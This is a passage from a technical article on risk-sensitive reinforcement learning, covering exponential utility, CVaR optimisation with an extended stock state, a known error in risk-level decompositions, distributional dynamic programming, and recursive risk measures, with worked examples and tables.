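3. Let φ(*h*) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or *h*. By the translation property, adding any amount *x* to both sides must preserve the indifference:

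½*f*(*x*) + ½*f*(*x* + *h*) = *f*(*x* + φ(*h*)).

Differentiating twice with respect to *h* and then setting *h* to 0 gives *f*″(*x*) = 4φ″(0)*f*′(*x*). The ratio of *f*″ to *f*′ is therefore constant, so *f* is linear or exponential. This condition, constant absolute risk aversion, also determined which smooth utilities of the total a Markov reward can express.

Requiring continuity excludes at least one useful objective, maximising the worst possible return. A planner can do this by working backwards, as chess programs do when they assume the opponent's best reply. But the worst possible return is not continuous, because a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster lowers it as much as certain disaster does.

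The theorem also holds for *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which the agent stores the whole distribution of the return for each state and action instead of just its average. The extra detail doesn't solve the problem, because the planner still has to discard continuations before it has information about what they will be combined with.

Storing distributions does help to evaluate a fixed policy. In practice the agent keeps an approximation, such as a list of *N* quantiles, and Marthe and colleagues show that its error grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. In a 70-step test with 1,000 quantiles, the actual error was about half the theoretical limit. Some statistics do not need the whole distribution. For example, the variance of a fixed policy's return follows from the return's mean and mean square, which can both be calculated backwards, although a planner cannot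 minimise the variance that way.

For exponential utility, Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the backward equation in 1972. Write C[X] = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)] for the certainty equivalent, with λ below zero for a risk-averse agent. Then

Q_h(*s*, *a*) = C[*r*] + (1/λ) log Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) exp(λ max Q_{h+1}(*s*′, *a*′)).

The planner replaces each average in the ordinary equation with a certainty equivalent. With λ = −0.5, the courier still sells at the harbour, but the ferry is now worth

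−1 − 2 log(0.8e⁻⁵ + 0.2e⁻²·⁵) ≈ 6.65,

so the courier takes the road, which is still worth 7.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that, under the entropic risk measure, at least one policy that is optimal at the start is also optimal for every later subproblem. This is generally untrue of other risk measures. An agent that optimises the entropic risk measure therefore has no need to remember its gains and losses. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) applies this to a trader who holds an asset to offset another risk and pays a cost proportional to the size of each trade. With exponential utility and one asset, the best policy is to leave the holding alone while it lies within a band, and otherwise to trade just enough to reach the nearer edge. The band depends on the date and the state of the market, but not on the trader's past gains or losses.

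### What discounting changes

The earlier example of a delayed gamble showed that discounting breaks the step-by-step structure of exponential utility. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed in 1987 that an agent can still plan backwards if it uses a different utility at each step. After *h* steps, the remaining return is multiplied by γ^h, so the agent should plan with a risk coefficient of λγ^h instead of λ. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent is about a tenth as risk-averse after 22 steps as it was at the start.

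The best action in a state can therefore change with time. Liu and Koenig note that with discounting there may be no stationary optimal policy, whereas without discounting one always exists if the rewards are all non-negative or all non-positive. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids time-dependent policies by optimising a stationary substitute for the original objective.

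As λγ^h shrinks, the agent's behaviour becomes nearly risk-neutral, but how small the coefficient must be can depend sensitively on the discount factor. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives an example in which one policy has a higher average return than another at every discount factor except one half, where they tie. As the discount factor approaches one half, the range of risk aversion over which the first policy stays optimal shrinks to zero. At exactly one half, the second policy is optimal for every coefficient between about −3.49 and 0.

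### Remembering the reward collected so far

An agent that violates the translation property needs to know how much reward it has already earned, so we can add the running total to the state, as with Markov rewards. If there is no discounting, a backward planner can then optimise the expected utility of the total reward over a fixed number of steps, for any utility function.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this method for CVaR in 2011. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the agent can use the added number, often called the *stock*, to determine how its next action will affect the distribution as seen from the start. Marthe and colleagues say that the method does not contradict their theorem but takes much more computation, since even a small problem can have a continuous range of possible totals.

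CVaR needs more than this, because it violates independence. Bäuerle and Ott relied on a formula by Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, in which the average over the worst share α of results is

CVaR = max over *b* of { *b* − (1/α) E[max(*b* − X, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold *b*, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below *b*. This is an expected-utility problem, and a planner can solve it by working backwards if the state includes how much of the threshold remains. The planner then searches for the best *b*.

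The table applies this to the coin toss that gives 10 on heads, using the worst half of results. Each score is the threshold minus twice the average shortfall.

| Threshold | Take the sure 1 on tails | Gamble on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | −1 | 3 |

The highest score is 5, which comes from setting the threshold at 10 and planning to gamble on tails. Ordinary backward planning discarded this plan. On tails, the agent still needs 10 to reach the threshold. The sure 1 would leave it 9 short and the gamble 5 short on average, so it gambles. It keeps to its original plan even though the sure 1 has the higher CVaR from that point on, so it is a resolute agent in the sense discussed earlier.

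*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same combination of an extended state and an outer search for *static* risk measures, which apply once to the total. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method to maximise CVaR with a reward learned from people's judgements. In that problem, the agent gains nothing by randomising once the threshold is fixed.

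The method is awkward to train because the shortfall is known only at the end, so the agent gets no reward along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the usual equations can have meaningless solutions unless the planner restricts which value functions it considers. Its version gives a reward at every step and does not need that restriction.

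### An error in a popular method for CVaR

The stock can take any value, so researchers looked for a number that is easier to track. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level, which is the share of worst results that still counts. It always lies between 0 and 1. Many papers adopted the method, and several offered proofs that it finds the best policy if the planner divides the risk levels finely enough. In 2023 Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can miss the best policy however finely the planner divides them.

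In their example, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and wants the highest average over its worst half of results. State 2 always pays 10. In state 1, a safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the safe action, the worst half consists of the zeros, so CVaR is 0. With the risky action, it consists of all the −50s and some of the 10s, and CVaR is

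(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method reports 4.

We can think of CVaR as a game against an adversary who decides how much of the worst half comes from each state. The agent should choose its policy before the adversary moves. Chow's method lets the agent respond to the adversary's decision:

| Share of the worst half from state 1 | Value with the safe action | Value with the risky action | Value the method uses |
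|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The adversary can reduce the safe action's value to 0 by choosing 100%, and the risky action's value to −14 by choosing 40%. But if the agent can switch actions in response, the adversary's best choice is 60%. Both actions are then worth 4, so the method could return the risky action.

The calculation is correct for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, which may be why the error went unnoticed. Hau and colleagues found that a similar method for *entropic value at risk*, a related measure, can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. Quantiles allow a correct version of the method because their formula has no minimising adversary. The errors do not affect methods that track the reward collected so far.

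Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to policies that choose actions according to the current risk level. Such a policy's calculated value can be higher than its true CVaR, because different parts of the calculation are based on different assumptions about which results are the worst. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels, so a better algorithm would not make it possible, in general, to train one such policy for every risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

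### Planning with distributions and a stock

Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combined distributional reinforcement learning with the stock. Their agent starts with a stock *c*₀, which the designer can choose, and after each reward *r* the stock *c* becomes (*c* + *r*)/γ. Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of the current step, so that

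*c*₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(*c*ₜ + Gₜ),

where Gₜ is the return from step *t* onwards. By controlling the distribution of *c*ₜ + Gₜ, the agent controls the distribution it cared about at the start, provided that the factor γᵗ does not change its preferences.

The method therefore has two conditions. *Indifference to mixtures*, a weak form of independence, means that if one policy's distribution is at least as good as another's from every starting state, it is still at least as good when chance picks the starting state. *Indifference to discounting* means that multiplying all results by γ never reverses a weak preference. Pires and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. If either fails, there is a problem in which an agent that knows the best achievable distributions and picks the action that looks best at each step still ends up with a suboptimal policy.

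With discounting and no fixed end, the guarantee also requires the objective to be *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the return distribution changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. Some condition of this kind is needed. Suppose that at each step an agent can either finish for a reward of 1 or wait and receive nothing, and it wants only to maximise the probability of a return above zero. Waiting one more step doesn't lower this probability, because the discounted reward for finishing later is still positive. If the agent breaks ties in favour of waiting, it waits forever and gets zero.

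| Objective | Fixed end, no discounting | Fixed end, discounting | No fixed end, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average shortfall below a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exponential utility | Yes | No | No |

Exponential utility is the only risk-averse objective in Marthe and colleagues' theorem, but it cannot be optimised step by step once there is discounting, because it is sensitive to the size of the stakes. A planner can solve this by also tracking how much discounting has already occurred, as Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder did in 2014.

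For problems with a fixed end and no discounting, the method can optimise at least one objective that is not an expected utility. This objective scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. It violates continuity, since any chance of a loss is as bad as a certain loss, but it is indifferent to mixtures. With no fixed end, Pires and colleagues prove that every objective that is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. They do not know whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary, so the method might be able to optimise an objective there that is not an expected utility. CVaR is Lipschitz but not indifferent to mixtures, so the agent has to optimise it through a threshold.

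Pires and colleagues tested a neural-network version on small grids. On one grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and had to end with a given return. By changing only the initial stock, they got a single trained agent to aim for returns from −8 to 7, and its average return was within 0.15 of each target they tried. On another grid, the agent could walk to a safe reward of 1, or risk losing 2 on the way to a reward of 3. It usually chose the safe reward when it maximised its average return over a small percentage of worst outcomes, and took the risk more often as that percentage grew.

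It also sometimes got nothing, which is never optimal on that grid. Errors in its estimates could make all actions look equally good, so it moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ made its negative stock more negative, until no reward could offset it.

In the video game Pong, the agent had to produce a chosen score difference instead of winning by as much as possible. It came within 0.3 on average for targets from −4 to 2, but reached only 2.26 when the target was 4. Pires and colleagues suspect that it had too little useful experience of high scores. They also cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because their discount factor made a point scored at 25 seconds worth only about a third of a point. The experiments show that one network can learn many attitudes to risk in short tasks, but don't show whether it can do so in long ones.

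### Adjusting for risk at every step

Another approach is to change the objective so that backward planning works by definition. A *recursive* objective gives a plan the value

V(now) = W(reward now, certainty equivalent of V(next step)),

where W combines the present with the future. David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed preferences of this kind in 1978. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin later used a version that separates dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, which a single utility function for consumption would tie together. *Nested* risk measures apply the same idea to measures such as CVaR.

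Applying the risk adjustment at each step restores backward planning, but it can rank policies differently from adjusting the total once. In the coin-toss example, nested CVaR first values the options available after tails, with the sure amount at 1 and the gamble at 0. It then takes the worse half of the first toss, which is tails.

| Plan | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on heads, a sure 1 on tails | 1 | 1 |
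| 10 on heads, the gamble on tails | 5 | 0 |

The plan with the gamble gives 0 with probability ¼ and 10 with probability ¾. If a single draw decided the outcome, nested CVaR would value the plan at 5. Splitting the draw into two tosses lowers the value to 0, although the final probabilities are the same. In terms of Hammond's argument, the agent keeps separability and dynamic consistency but gives up the irrelevance of the tree.

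Repeated risk adjustments can make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose it can take 100 independent bets, each with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1. The average total over the worst half of outcomes is about 406. Nested CVaR at the same 50% level includes only the loss at every step, so the series has a value of −100 and the agent would decline it. For someone who cares about the total, this is a strong reason to keep a static objective and accept the extra memory it requires.

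With exponential utility and no discounting, adjusting for risk at every step gives the same answer as adjusting once, which is why Howard and Matheson's equation works. With discounting, the answers can differ. Take the earlier agent with λ = −0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, choosing between a sure 5 and the gamble on 11, both paid two steps later. The static objective, which adjusts the discounted total once, favours the gamble. The recursive objective, which adjusts at every step, values the gamble at 4.06 when it is due and discounts that to 1.01. The sure 5 is discounted to 1.25, so the agent takes it, as it would if the payment were immediate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that this recursive objective always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. This makes it easier to use than the static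 objective, but it does not approximate the static objective's attitude to delayed risks.

Recursive objectives can also include memory. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, considers agents whose patience and attitude to risk depend on what has happened to them, for instance because they get used to high consumption. He merges two histories if they end in the same state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent after the same next step is added to both. The merged groups are the smallest memory that supports his recursive representation of the agent's preferences, so the agent may not need to remember its whole past.

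Haskell's axioms include dynamic consistency, so the agent never regrets a plan merely because time has passed. But he notes a result by Antoine Bommier and colleagues that few ways of calculating certainty equivalents remain if a recursive agent must also never prefer a plan whose whole course is worse whatever happens.
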